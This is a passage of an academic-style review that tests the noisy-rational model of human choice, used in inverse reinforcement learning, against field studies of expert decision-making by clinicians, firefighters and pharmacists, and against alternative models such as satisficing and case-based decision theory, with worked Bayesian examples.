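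McCormack, Wiggins and colleagues (2014), in *Expert and competent non-expert visual cues during simulated diagnosis in intensive care*, tracked doctors' eyes instead of asking them what they looked at. Senior specialists and trainees from a children's hospital assessed a mannequin of a baby in breathing difficulty while a nurse briefed them. Over the first 90 seconds, the specialists looked at the mannequin's head and face for an average of about 11 seconds and the trainees for 3. The trainees looked at the nurse for about 8 seconds, and the specialists for less than half a second. The recordings were usable for only five specialists and nine trainees, and they show where the doctors looked but not how they decided. Still, they suggest that two people at the same bedside can take in different information.

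### Doctors on the telephone and in the operating room

Irvine, Van Der Meer and Megiddo (2025), in *Expert decision-making in clinicians*, studied doctors who answer calls about urgently ill patients and decide where each patient should go. Some patients need a hospital bed, while others can attend an outpatient clinic or wait for tests. Irvine, a consultant (a senior hospital doctor), observed five other consultants and three trainees taking calls at a UK hospital, and interviewed them for three to five minutes immediately afterward. She also recorded her own thoughts when she took calls. The study covered 67 decisions, with 41 made by the other consultants, six by Irvine and 20 by trainees.

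Irvine and the doctors sorted the decisions into categories adapted from Klein's work. These included deliberation and choosing from options that someone else had presented. Both consultants and trainees most often based their decisions on prototypes. The consultants never see the patient in their job, but they described much the same one-at-a-time procedure as the fire commanders.

The trainees' decisions also fell mostly under prototypes, but the trainees mostly described thinking of several solutions and deliberating between them, unless a patient clearly had to be admitted. Irvine and colleagues do not explain how both can be true. A trainee may have matched the patient to a familiar type and then compared several ways of dealing with that type. If so, an observer cannot assume that a decision involved no comparison just because a researcher classed it as a prototype.

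Consultants deliberated when they stepped outside their expertise. The research took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the hospital's rule was that anyone who might have the virus should go to a different department. Two consultants tried to judge for themselves whether callers' patients had it. These calls were long, sometimes involved colleagues, and left the consultants uneasy about their decisions. They said they wanted to spare the other department work, and one also thought this would improve their own unit's reputation. An observer who assumed that every choice on the phone was about the patient's health would have missed both motives.

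One of Irvine's own calls shows how much such an observer could miss even if he heard every word. A paramedic rang about a 42-year-old woman with chest pain, and Irvine decided she did not need to come in urgently. While the paramedic was talking, Irvine was reading the woman's records. She found a recent hospital visit with matching symptoms and used the letter about it to dismiss a heart attack and a blood clot in the lungs. She then looked at a chest X-ray for a couple of seconds to satisfy herself that the woman did not have a tear in the aorta. Irvine sent the woman for outpatient tests because she believed the risk was low, but someone who only heard the call might think she was willing to take a chance with the patient's heart.

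The study has obvious weaknesses. Irvine was a subject, the only observer, and a colleague of most of the people she observed. The consultants may have tidied up their reasoning when they described it, even only a few minutes later. Irvine and colleagues checked their conclusions by asking four consultants whether the findings matched their experience, but two of the four had already taken part. However, the study's categories allowed for deliberation, and some decisions were classified that way.

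The highest clinical figure for recognition comes from anesthesia. Schnittker, Marshall and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Decision Pathways in Challenging Airway Management Episodes*, used the critical decision method to interview experienced anesthesia providers about times when they had struggled to keep a patient's airway open. They classed the vast majority of the decisions as recognition-primed. Marsden, Kellett and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding pre-hospital blood transfusion decision-making for injured patients*, put that share at 91 percent and say it replicates Klein's result for firefighters. The comparison is fair but limited, because the anesthesia study used the same interview technique as Klein and so relied on the same kind of recollection.

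In the few remaining decisions, the anesthesia providers compared options side by side. Schnittker and colleagues add that even these comparisons depended on recognizing the situation. An expert can know at once what has gone wrong and still hesitate between two familiar remedies.

### Recognition as a label

Marsden and colleagues' study shows how easily researchers can apply the RPD model without testing it. They interviewed ten doctors from two air ambulance services in the south of England about how they decide to give blood to injured patients before the patients reach a hospital. All the doctors had at least five years' experience. The interviews lasted about half an hour and focused more on the doctors' general practice than on tracing one incident step by step. The researchers named one of their main themes "recognition-primed analysis" and concluded that the model can represent these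 decisions. They did not count how many decisions the doctors made by recognition or ask whether another account would fit equally well.

The noisy-rational model might fit some of what the doctors said. They described gathering information, analyzing it and then deciding. In nine of the ten interviews, they talked about weighing the benefits of a transfusion against its harms. This is a comparison of two options, giving blood or withholding it, which the model describes directly. Other remarks sound more like recognition, such as one doctor's comment that experienced clinicians make a judgment within seconds and then check it. The evidence suggests that the doctors often recognized severe bleeding quickly but had more trouble deciding what to do about less severe cases.

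All the doctors in the study agreed that a patient whose heart was about to stop from blood loss needed a transfusion immediately, but they differed about other cases. Suppose one doctor gives a patient blood and another would not. They may disagree about whether the patient is bleeding, especially since one of the services measured blood lactate, a sign of poor circulation, and the other did not. They may agree about the bleeding but disagree about what a transfusion would achieve, as those in the study did. Or they may be responding to their colleagues. One doctor said that some people treated it as a badge of honor to bring in a patient without having given blood. An observer would see the same difference in behavior in each case, but only in the last would the doctors have different goals.

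In *Community pharmacists' decision-making patterns in clinical prescription checking*, Elgebli, Hall and Phipps (2025) asked 12 pharmacists in England to think aloud while checking three made-up prescriptions. They sorted the pharmacists' statements into four categories from the RPD model (goals, cues, expectancies and actions) and put anything that did not fit into a separate theme. The pharmacists mostly looked for familiar patterns and became more analytical when something seemed unusual. But sorting statements this way will turn up goals, cues, expectancies and actions whether or not people compare their options, so the results could not have counted against the model. It is also doubtful that all the pharmacists were experts, since seven of the 12 had worked in community pharmacy for no more than three years.

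One prescription was for a 39-year-old woman who was taking a blood pressure drug and folic acid, and it included a daily dose of aspirin. All 12 pharmacists worked out that she might be pregnant and were prepared to supply the drugs, though four would have confirmed the pregnancy first. Only three identified the purpose of the aspirin, which was to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy. Many of the others had seen pregnant women take such doses but did not know exactly why. Most of the pharmacists were supplying something that looked familiar and safe, but an observer who knew the medical reason for the aspirin would naturally, and mistakenly, infer that they were trying to prevent pre-eclampsia.

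The pharmacists could also share a belief and act differently. Ten of them noticed that a painkiller prescribed for a 65-year-old man could cause stomach bleeding. Four would have held the prescription back and called the doctor, four would have supplied it with advice, and two thought he needed no protection if he was taking it only once. The danger they all noticed is not enough to explain these different choices. They may have disagreed about how large the risk was, or about how much trouble it was worth to avoid it.

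### How much deliberation an observer should expect

The figures for recognition vary widely, and in some of the studies there is no figure at all.

| Work | People and method | Share decided by recognition | When people deliberated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air defense (Kaempf and colleagues) | 31 AEGIS personnel, interviews about 14 incidents | 95% of courses of action | In 5% of decisions about what to do |
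| Tank platoons (Klein's chapter) | Cadets, 55 decision points | 42% | Often, in their first ten days of training |
| Difficult airways (Schnittker and colleagues) | Experienced anesthesia providers, interviews about a past incident | 91%, according to Marsden and colleagues | In a few cases, after recognizing the situation |
| Telephone triage (Irvine and colleagues) | Six consultants and three trainees, 67 decisions observed or self-recorded | Prototypes most common | Over possible COVID-19, and among trainees |
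| Blood transfusion (Marsden and colleagues) | Ten air ambulance doctors, general interviews | Not measured | When the benefit of giving blood was uncertain |
| Prescription checks (Elgebli and colleagues) | 12 pharmacists thinking aloud over three simulated cases | Not measured | When a prescription looked unusual |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because the researchers asked about different kinds of decision and drew the line between recognition and deliberation in different places. Still, people deliberated in fairly consistent circumstances. Doctors faced with a new virus deliberated because the situation was unfamiliar, as had the firefighters at the pumping station. Inexperience seems to have had a similar effect on the cadets and the trainee doctors.

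Time pressure matters less than one might expect. In his chapter, Klein reports that experienced design engineers who were under no time pressure used recognition at 60 percent of 51 difficult decision points, a higher share than among forest fire managers. The nature of the task seems to matter at least as much. Klein adds in his report that people are more likely to compare options when they need the best one or when many factors interact. He thinks it would probably be a mistake to choose a nuclear waste site by taking the first acceptable idea, and just as much a mistake to compare the features of different options when an engine fails during takeoff.

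An observer who knew how often a person deliberates could make some allowance for it. Return to the fire officer who goes inside a burning house, and to the observer who believes that β is 5 and is therefore 99 percent sure that she prefers this to attacking from outside. Now suppose that she compares options in only a share d of her decisions, and that the rest of the time the inside attack simply comes to mind, whatever her goals. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she prefers the inside attack, once he has seen her go in, is

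(0.993·d + 1 − d) / (d + 2·(1 − d))

If d is 45 percent, the share of decisions in which the forest fire managers compared actions, he should be 64 percent sure. If d is 5 percent, as on the cruisers, he should be 51 percent sure, which is hardly more than before he saw her. These numbers assume that her goals don't influence which action comes to mind. The more they do, the more he can learn. But he cannot take the value of d from another profession, or even from the same person on an easier day. Irvine's consultants deliberated over one kind of call but seldom over the others, in the same job and during the same few months.

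## The defense of the noisy-rational model

Someone who infers goals from behavior could accept everything the field researchers report and still keep the noisy-rational model. On this defense, the model only has to predict what people do, and how they think is a question for psychologists.

### Acting as if one had calculated

The best-known version of this argument comes from the economist Milton Friedman's *Essays in Positive Economics* (1953), excerpted on the economics website Evonomics. Friedman proposed that an expert billiard player shoots as if he knew the formulas for the balls' paths and could work them out instantly. He did not believe that players make these calculations. He was confident in the hypothesis because players who could not somehow reach essentially the same result would not be experts. Mäki argues in *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions* that Friedman's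 essay mixes ambiguous and inconsistent ideas, from which readers can assemble several different positions.

If experience makes a fire commander's first idea about as good as the one he would have picked after a careful comparison, an observer who wrongly assumes he compared options may still predict his actions well.

But the goal of Friedman's billiard player is already known. Suppose instead that an observer is unsure whether a player is trying to pot a ball or leave his opponent a difficult shot. To apply Bayes' rule, the observer needs to know how likely the shot would be under each goal, including the one the player doesn't have. A false model of the demonstrator can therefore safely replace the true one only if it predicts roughly the right actions under every goal the observer is considering.

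Some pairs of models do pass this test. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) compares two models of someone who repeatedly chooses between two gambles and learns from the results. In one, she updates a probability distribution by Bayes' rule. In the other, she keeps a single running estimate and moves it part of the way toward each new result. The paper proves that both models assign the options the same values after any sequence of actions and rewards, so an observer who assumed the wrong model would still predict the same choices.

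### Three arguments for the exponential rule

Many rules make better options more likely, so defenders need a reason to prefer the exponential one. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) gave one in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where they tried to learn taxi drivers' preferences among routes. They assumed that a route's reward is a weighted sum of its features, such as miles of interstate and number of left turns, and looked for the weights. They required their model to match the drivers' average total for each feature. Many probability distributions over routes do this, and some favor particular routes without any basis in those features. Ziebart and colleagues chose the distribution with the greatest entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over the routes. Under this distribution, routes with equal rewards are equally likely, and a route's probability rises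 exponentially with its reward.

They tested the model on GPS records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. After fitting the weights on a fifth of the usable trips, they predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their starting points and destinations. On average, the predicted route matched 79 percent of the distance the driver covered, compared with 72 percent for a model that simply picked the fastest route. (Rawat and Rust describe this as correctly predicting nearly 80 percent of the paths, but the prediction matched at least 90 percent of the route on only 53 percent of trips.)

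This is fair evidence for the defense. Ziebart and colleagues did not know how the drivers chose their routes, and an experienced cab driver may well take a familiar road without thinking of another. Yet the model predicted routes better than the alternatives tested. However, none of those alternatives modeled habit or recognition, and simply predicting the fastest route achieved most of the model's accuracy. The researchers also fitted one set of weights to all 25 drivers, so the habits of individual drivers may have partly averaged out.

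One of the rivals also used an exponential rule but applied it at each intersection instead of to whole routes. Suppose three equally good routes lead to a destination, and two of them share their first road. The rule gives each route a probability of one third when applied to whole routes, but when applied at each intersection, it gives the separate route one half and the other two a quarter each. A defender of the noisy-rational model therefore also has to specify which options the person is choosing between.

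Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had reached an exponential rule a year earlier with less argument. They assumed that the expert tries to maximize her total reward and that her policy does not change. The better an action is, the more likely she should be to take it, especially if the observer is confident in her ability. They expressed this as an exponential, with a confidence parameter that plays the same role as β, and explained that the resulting distribution fits their assumptions and is "easy to reason with." Other rules would also fit those assumptions, so their argument for the exponential is mainly that it is convenient.

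Their simulations are more persuasive. One demonstrator was a program that had stopped learning before its policy became optimal, and another looked only a limited number of steps ahead. Neither flaw is random noise, but the method still recovered the reward functions more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm did. However, both programs aimed to pick the highest-value action, which the fire commanders said they did not do.

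Economists can derive the formula without supposing that anyone makes mistakes. In the approach that John Rust developed in the 1980s from earlier work by Daniel McFadden, a person always takes the action with the highest total value, but the observer cannot see all of that value. Write the total as Q(a) + u(a), where Q(a) is the part the observer can model, including later consequences, and u(a) is a hidden influence known only to the person. If the hidden influences are independent across actions and follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, with scale σ, then

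P(a) = exp(Q(a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(b)/σ)

This is the noisy-rational rule with 1/σ in place of β. A low β now means that the person is responding to a lot that the observer cannot see, whereas Ramachandran and Amir treat it as a sign that the person chooses badly.

The economists' version seems the best suited to experts. The neonatal nurses, for example, were acting on cues outside the chart, which an economist could put into u(a). But to apply the formula to a series of choices, the economist also has to assume that, given the observable situation, the hidden influences on one choice are independent of those on the next. This may not hold for experts, because a sign that only the nurse can see may last all night, and a habit may last a career. Rawat and Rust call the assumption restrictive and say that economists make it to keep the computation manageable.

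Rawat and Rust mention another derivation, by Matejka and McKay (2015), in which people choose how much information to acquire about their options, and acquiring it takes effort. This gives the model's defenders some support, because if such different accounts of choice all lead to the same formula, an observer may not need to know which of them is true. However, none of these accounts assumes that people stop at the first acceptable option.

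### Satisficing as an average shortfall

Jeon and colleagues try to derive the formula from satisficing itself. They represent a satisficer by her expected reward, which they set equal to the best available reward minus a shortfall ε:

Σ P(c)·r(c) = r_max − ε

If ε is 0, she always takes the best option. The largest possible ε is the gap between the best option and the worst. (The paper prints this gap with its sign reversed.)

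Many probability distributions have the same average reward. Like Ziebart and colleagues, Jeon and colleagues choose the one with the greatest entropy, to assume nothing else about the person. By a standard result, the logarithm of each option's probability then equals β times its reward, plus a constant. Each extra point of reward therefore multiplies an option's probability by the same factor, which is the exponential rule.

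As long as the options differ in reward, only one value of β produces the required average. β is infinite when ε is 0 and falls as ε grows. It reaches 0 when the person does only as well as someone choosing at random, and is negative when she does worse. Jeon and colleagues conclude that satisficing and noisy rationality are "in fact equivalent."

The mathematics is sound, but representing the person by her expected reward changes Simon's rule. His threshold applies to every choice, so a satisficer does not knowingly take an option below it. The derivation constrains only the average reward, so someone could meet the constraint by usually taking the best option and occasionally a terrible one.

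### Four ways into a burning house

Suppose a fire officer can attack a fire through the side door, the front door, the roof or the back door, and that by her own goals these are worth 10, 8, 2 and 0. She takes the first option she thinks of that is worth at least 7. She always thinks of the front door first, so she always uses it, and her average reward is 8. The noisy-rational model, which chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(β × its worth), gives the same average when β is about 0.215. Its probabilities for the four options are then about 0.51, 0.33, 0.09 and 0.06.

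The averages agree, but the behavior is quite different. The model predicts that she will use the side door more than any other way in, although she never uses it. It also predicts that she will choose the roof or the back door about 15 percent of the time, although neither is acceptable to her. Jeon and colleagues prove an equivalence between average rewards, which does not extend to the rule by which a satisficer stops searching.

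If the roof and the back door become impassable, the officer still thinks of the front door, accepts it and gets a reward of 8. But 8 is now the lowest reward available, so the model can match her average reward only as β goes to minus infinity. In Jeon and colleagues' terms, she is now "anti-rational," although her behavior hasn't changed.

An observer trying to learn her goals can go wrong in the same example. Suppose all four ways in are open again, and he knows that one of the two doors is worth 10 to her and the other 8, but not which is which. He considers both possibilities equally likely and uses a β of 0.215, the value that matches her true average. Each time she goes in at the front, his odds that she values the front door most rise by a factor of about 1.5. After she has done so at ten fires, he is almost 99 percent sure that the front door is worth more to her, when in fact the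 other door is.

### When maximum entropy is the cautious choice

A defender can reply that the example depends on the order in which options come to the officer's mind, which an observer seldom knows. Guessing the order is risky. If the observer were certain that she thinks of the front door first and finds it acceptable, and she then used the side door, his model would have given her action a probability of 0. The exponential rule gives every option a probability above 0. If he knows only how well she does on average, he can use maximum entropy to avoid assuming more than that.

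This reply is good but limited, because the cautious answer depends on what the observer knows. Suppose he knows that she accepts any option worth at least 7, but not the order in which she considers them. Maximum entropy then gives the two doors a probability of 0.5 each and the roof and back door 0. She would choose this way if her ideas came in random order and she took the first acceptable one. Her average reward would be 9, but the exponential rule with that average gives probabilities of 0.65, 0.30, 0.03 and 0.01. Not knowing the search order therefore doesn't lead to the exponential rule on its own.

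The rule does much better when the threshold is also unknown. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10, and the order is again random. If the threshold is above 8, only the side door is acceptable. If it is between 2 and 8, she is equally likely to use either door, and if it is below 2, each door and the roof are equally likely. The combined probabilities are close to those of the noisy-rational model with the same average, for which β is about 0.32.

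| Way in | Worth | Front door first, threshold 7 | Noisy-rational, β = 0.215 | Random order and threshold | Noisy-rational, β = 0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side door | 10 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Front door | 8 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Roof | 2 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Back door | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Average reward | | 8 | 8 | 8.7 | 8.7 |

A group of satisficers with different standards and habits can therefore look noisy-rational even though none of them is. This may partly explain why the rule predicted the pooled trips of 25 taxi drivers fairly well. The defense is strongest when an observer wants to summarize many people and doesn't know what comes to mind first for any of them.

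This defense is much weaker when the observer watches one expert repeatedly. He may not know which option she thinks of first, but she may still think of the same one each time. Ramachandran and Amir multiply the probabilities of an expert's separate actions because her policy stays the same. But a fixed habit of the kind the RPD model predicts is also an unchanging policy. The observer in the example became sure of something false because he counted one such habit as ten independent choices.

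All these figures hold only if the observer has listed the right options, and they don't show how much a given error in predicting choices distorts the inferred rewards.

### Current uses and tests against people's choices

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes the noisy-rational model as the standard model of human decision-making. The paper is about training language models on people's judgments of which of two answers is better, where the objection about options that never came to mind has little force because the person sees both answers. It criticizes the usual practice of fixing one value of β for all the data, which treats people's errors as uniform random noise even when they come from a systematic bias. It proposes varying β so that comparisons likely to reflect bias count for less.

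*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) extends the model to someone who is still finding out what is good for her. It assumes that she always follows the exponential rule using her current estimate of the reward, and that the average error in her estimates shrinks toward zero as she makes more choices. The rule represents only her inability to optimize, so her learning has to come from the changing estimates. Researchers have also applied the rule to the choices that language models make in games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same unit of utility in every game because β depends on that unit.

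None of these uses shows that the model is true of people, and neither would a perfect fit to their choices. If the reward of each action is set to the logarithm of its probability and β to 1, the exponential rule exactly reproduces any behavior in which every action has some chance of occurring. Rawat and Rust point out that this trivial estimate always fits but generally differs from the true rewards. A defender who appeals to prediction therefore has to show that the model predicts well in circumstances other than those it was fitted to.

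Rawat and Rust cite some evidence of this kind. Todd and Wolpin (2006) and Lee and colleagues (2026) fitted models of this general type to the control groups in field experiments and accurately predicted how the treatment groups' behavior would change. Lee and colleagues studied readers of serialized fiction, who decide after each episode whether to continue. That decision is very different from those made at a fire, and the alternative of stopping is always obvious.

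*Who is More Bayesian* (2025) compares the exponential rule with another account of human error, using the choices of 221 people from an experiment that El-Gamal and Grether reported in 1995. Participants judged which of two cages the experimenters had drawn a sample from. In El-Gamal and Grether's model, people guess at random 38 percent of the time and otherwise follow Bayes' rule, so they would get even the easiest cases wrong 19 percent of the time. The model fits those cases especially badly. A model based on the exponential rule, with the same number of parameters, fits significantly better. This supports the idea that people make fewer mistakes when the options differ more. But the participants knew both options and what counted as a right answer, so the experiment did not test satisficing.

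In other cases, choice data cannot settle how people think. *Bias or Optimality?* (2025) examines tasks in which people repeatedly choose between options with uncertain payoffs. A model of Bayesian learners and a model of learners with a confirmation bias both fit the choices fairly well. A simpler model without the bias did not, because it could not explain how rarely people switched options. An observer who only needed to predict these choices could perhaps use either of the first two models, but only one of them implies that the people were biased.

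The closest test on professionals that Rawat and Rust mention concerns tennis. Anderson and colleagues (2025) could take the goal as known, since a server wants to win the game, and infer players' beliefs about their chances from where they chose to serve. They found that the professionals did not serve optimally and attributed this to distorted beliefs, but serving out of habit might look much the same. Rawat and Rust write that there is relatively little work on inferring the rewards of boundedly rational people, or on telling whether satisficing comes from an inability to optimize or from irrational beliefs.

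## The proposal to model how experts actually decide

If the usual demonstrator model is wrong about experts, an obvious remedy is to write a better one. An observer who knows that commanders take the first workable idea can infer their goals from their actions without assuming comparisons that never took place. The simplest such models change only the rule for when the expert stops considering options. More ambitious ones also model the memory that supplies the first idea, or the particular ways people plan badly.

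### What a satisficer's choice reveals

Suppose for now that the observer knows which options the demonstrator considered, and in what order. Call her acceptance threshold t. If she rejected options 1 to k − 1 and accepted option k, the probability of what she did is

P = 1 if r(1), …, r(k − 1) < t ≤ r(k), and 0 otherwise

Options she never reached do not appear in the formula, so her behavior is compatible with any reward for them.

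For example, suppose a fire officer values a rescue plan by the minutes it saves, minus w minutes for each percentage point of risk that one of her crew will be badly hurt, and an observer wants to learn w. At one fire, she rejects a plan that would save ten minutes at 5 points of risk and accepts one that would save six minutes at 1 point. If t is her threshold for accepting a plan, then 10 − 5w < t ≤ 6 − w, so w is greater than 1. At another fire, she rejects a plan that would save two minutes at no risk and accepts one that would save eight minutes at 2 points. Now 2 < t ≤ 8 − 2w, so w is less than 3. The observer can't narrow w further than between one and three minutes per point of risk, but he didn't need to know her threshold or assume that it was the same at both fires.

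Now suppose a better plan was available at the first fire, one that would have saved ten minutes at 2 points of risk, but she never thought of it. An observer who included this plan in the choice set and assumed she took the best option would conclude that w is at least 4, which the second fire rules out. If he used the noisy-rational model instead, he could attribute the conflict to random error, even though she followed her own rule perfectly both times.

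An observer using the satisficing model learns much less from the most common case in the field studies, in which the expert thinks of only one option. If the officer accepts her first plan, which saves five minutes at 1.5 points of risk, then 5 − 1.5w is at least t. Without knowing t, the observer learns nothing about w. If he assumes that her threshold never changes, he can use the second fire, which showed that t is greater than 2, to conclude that w is less than 2. But Simon thought that thresholds change with the supply of good options, so this bound on w may be wrong.

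An observer who sees only the final action can infer even less. Caplin and Dean (2010), in *Search, Choice, and Revealed Preference*, point out that without further assumptions, satisficing is compatible with any pattern of final choices. Lecture slides from Columbia University give the reasoning. If the search order can change each time, any choice can be explained by supposing that every option is acceptable and the person found the chosen one first. If the order never changes, a satisficer's choices look exactly like those of someone maximizing a reward. That apparent reward would rank the acceptable options by how early they come to mind, so inferring it would be the mistake the satisficing model was meant to prevent.

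The remedy therefore requires data on the search. Dean (2017) notes in the slides *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data* that a satisficer should choose the last option she looked at, unless she looked at them all. *A Satisficing Choice Model* applies the same idea to consumers, with an experiment that recorded what people looked at and what they chose.

### A laboratory test of the stopping rule

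Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, tested satisficing against a version of the noisy-rational model. New York University undergraduates chose from 10, 20 or 40 amounts of money on a screen, each written in words as three or seven additions and subtractions. Even with no time limit, they missed the largest amount in 38 percent of rounds.

In the main experiment, 76 students could change their selection as often as they liked for two minutes. Their payment depended on what they had selected at a random moment, which they learned only afterward, so it was in their interest to keep the best sum they had found selected. This method shows when a student found something better and whether she then went on searching, though it does not record everything she looked at.

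For 68 of the 76 students, the changes went from smaller to larger sums far more consistently than chance would explain, as expected if they worked out one sum at a time. Caplin and colleagues then estimated the threshold at which these students stopped. They allowed for some inconsistency by setting the probability of stopping at a sum worth v to Φ(v − t), where t is the threshold and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A student is equally likely to stop or continue at the threshold, and stops 84 percent of the time at a dollar above it. An observer inferring goals could soften the strict satisficing formula in the same way, so that a single mistake by the expert would not rule out the expert's true goal.

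The estimated thresholds ranged from about $6 with ten complicated sums to nearly $16 with 40 simple ones. They matched about 86 percent of the decisions to stop or continue when the sums were simple and 78 percent when they were complicated, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

In the rival model, students evaluate every sum on the screen but misjudge each one by a random amount. Caplin and colleagues drew these errors from the extreme value (Gumbel) distribution, which makes this the economists' form of the noisy-rational model. They fitted the size of the errors separately for each of the six combinations of set size and complexity, but the model predicted too few mistakes in all of them. With 40 complicated sums, students missed the best one 81 percent of the time and lost an average of $8.30, while the model predicted 44 percent and $2.48. It also predicted that students would switch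 to worse sums more often than they did.

This is good evidence that the noisy-rational model can fail when people have to search for their options. It is weaker evidence about experts, because the students' search was guided by the layout of the screen rather than by experience. About half of them worked from top to bottom, and those students did worse when the best sum was near the bottom.

The experimenters also knew what every option was worth and used this to estimate the thresholds, whereas someone inferring goals from real experts' behavior has to estimate what the options are worth. Even in this experiment, assuming a constant threshold would have been a mistake. The students' thresholds rose with the number of options, although Caplin and colleagues calculated that in an optimal search the threshold would depend only on the effort of evaluating an option and not on the number of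 options.

### Learning from acceptable demonstrations

Two recent papers relax the assumption of near-optimality without requiring the observer to know the order of search. In *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025) assume only that each demonstration was acceptable to the person who gave it, by standards that may change between demonstrations. Suppose someone lands a simulated spacecraft. If a machine lands closer to the pad and more smoothly than she did, she should accept its landing too, whatever her threshold and however she weighs closeness against smoothness. The researchers train the machine to beat the demonstrations by a margin on every such feature.

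They tested the method on landings by people who were not experts at the game. One version scored 193 on average, compared with 173 for the people. All the rival methods scored below zero, but so did three of the other four versions of their own method.

The method never estimates the person's weights or thresholds, so it produces acceptable behavior without identifying her goals. This is an advantage if a machine only has to do the same task at least as well as she does. But the guarantee does not cover a plan that is better in one respect and worse in another, such as one that would reach the victims sooner but put the crew in more danger. Judging whether such a plan is better overall requires knowing w.

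*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) still aims to infer rewards, but looks for a set of possible reward functions instead of a single one. The observer starts with a limit on how far each demonstrator's average result falls short of the best possible, and rejects any reward function under which a demonstrator would exceed her limit. For example, the officer who always enters by the front door chooses an option worth 8 points to her when the side door is worth 10. If the observer knows that she falls short by at most 2 points, he can conclude that no other way in is worth more than 2 points above the front door. This conclusion covers even doors she never thought of, and he doesn't mistakenly infer that the front door is worth the most to her.

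The paper also proves that if each seriously wrong reward function can be ruled out by some suitable demonstrator, a finite number of demonstrators can rule out all of them. The proof requires the limits to be close to how far the demonstrators really fall short. That would be hard to achieve for fire commanders, because nobody can say how much better the best possible action would have been.

### Models that store experience

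Several models of decision-making explain why the front door came to mind first, which a stopping rule does not. These models store past experience and use similarity to select an action.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995), in *Case-Based Decision Theory*, proposed that people value an action by how well it turned out before in similar situations. A stored case consists of a problem, the action taken and the result. The value of an action a in the current problem is

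U(a) = Σ s·u

The sum runs over the remembered cases in which the person took that action, s is the similarity of the old problem to the current one, and u is the utility of the old result, which depends on her goals. *Act similarity in case-based decision theory* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1997) explains that an action she has never tried has a value of zero. *Case-Based Optimization* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1996) interprets this default value as her aspiration level.

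Suppose an officer remembers two inside attacks. One was at a fire much like today's, with a similarity of 0.9, and turned out 3 points better than her aspiration level. The other was at a less similar fire, with a similarity of 0.4, and turned out 2 points worse. The inside attack is worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.4 × 2 = 1.9. If she has never tried an outside attack, its value is 0, so she goes inside again. She will keep doing so until bad experiences bring the total below zero, even if an outside attack would have been better.

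Her goals are difficult to recover from this model because it multiplies similarity by utility. Suppose the second fire had gone so badly that she gave up inside attacks. She may have minded the result a lot, or she may have thought that fire was very similar to today's. A utility of −7 with a similarity of 0.4 has the same effect as a utility of −3.5 with a similarity of 0.8.

Gilboa, Schmeidler and Wakker show in *Utility in Case-Based Decision Theory* (2002) that the two can be separated, but only by someone who knows what the person would choose if her memories were different. In one of their examples, President Clinton might have objected to intervening in Bosnia if the successful Gulf War and the capture of Noriega had never happened. They acknowledge that one real sequence of choices is usually not enough, since each new choice draws on a longer memory than the last. In practice, an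 observer would have to ask the officer what she would do now if a past fire had ended differently.

Case-based decision theory also only partly models recognition. The fire officers seldom recalled a particular past incident, and they seldom reported comparing actions, which the theory requires to find the highest total.

Instance-based learning, developed by Cleotilde Gonzalez and colleagues, is a more detailed theory of memory. In the version that Gonzalez, Lerch and Lebiere published in 2003, each stored instance holds a situation, a decision and how good the result was. Instances come to mind more easily if they are similar to the current situation, recent or frequent. The model estimates an action's value by averaging its past results, giving more weight to those that come to mind easily. A fire last week therefore gets more weight than the same fire ten years ago. As in case-based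 decision theory, the model represents a person's goals by the value she places on results. In a laboratory task, the experimenter can record every instance the person has experienced, but an observer inferring a fire commander's goals this way would need something like a record of 20 years of fires.

Modelers have also turned the RPD model into computer programs. Walter Warwick and colleagues described one in 2001 that stores past episodes as rows of cues, actions and results. The current cues activate the rows they resemble, and the activated rows together recommend an action. Because the program blends many episodes, it resembles a commander whose memories of individual fires have merged. Its record of which actions succeeded depends on someone's idea of success, so the goal is built in before the program makes a decision.

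Klein's prototypes include goals as well as actions, which suggests a different way to infer an expert's goals. The commander in the earlier example sent hoses to the first and second floors of an apartment building. Suppose that commanders do this at 90 percent of fires they recognize as vertical shaft fires and at 10 percent of those they think have spread through the building. An observer who thought the two readings equally likely beforehand should then be 90 percent sure that the commander recognized a shaft fire, and that his goal was therefore to put it out before it got out of control. The observer infers the commander's belief and goal together, so he is less likely to mistake one for the other. But he can find only goals that are already on his list of prototypes, which he would probably have to compile by interviewing commanders. He would also learn nothing about how much risk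 this commander would accept to reach the goal.

### Demonstrators who plan badly

IRL researchers have mostly instead modeled people as planners with specific flaws. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) models people who have false beliefs or give in to temptation. Suppose someone sets out for a vegetarian café but stops at a donut shop on the way. An observer who assumes that she planned well will infer that she wanted donuts. An observer who allows for temptation can also consider that she preferred the café but did not foresee the temptation. Someone who did foresee it might take a longer route to avoid the shop, which would look irrational to an observer who had not considered temptation. The observer infers the preferences and the flaw together by finding the combination that best explains the route.

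Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, modeled people who plan only part of the way, act, and then plan again. Their method simulates such planners for each goal on a list and keeps those whose partial plans match the observed actions. It can therefore recognize a goal from a failed attempt, for example when someone uses her only key on the wrong door. This is closer to how the commanders decided, since they also did not work out everything in advance. But these planners start from a goal and search for a way to reach it, while in the RPD model the goal and the action come to mind together.

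### Clinicians and naval commanders

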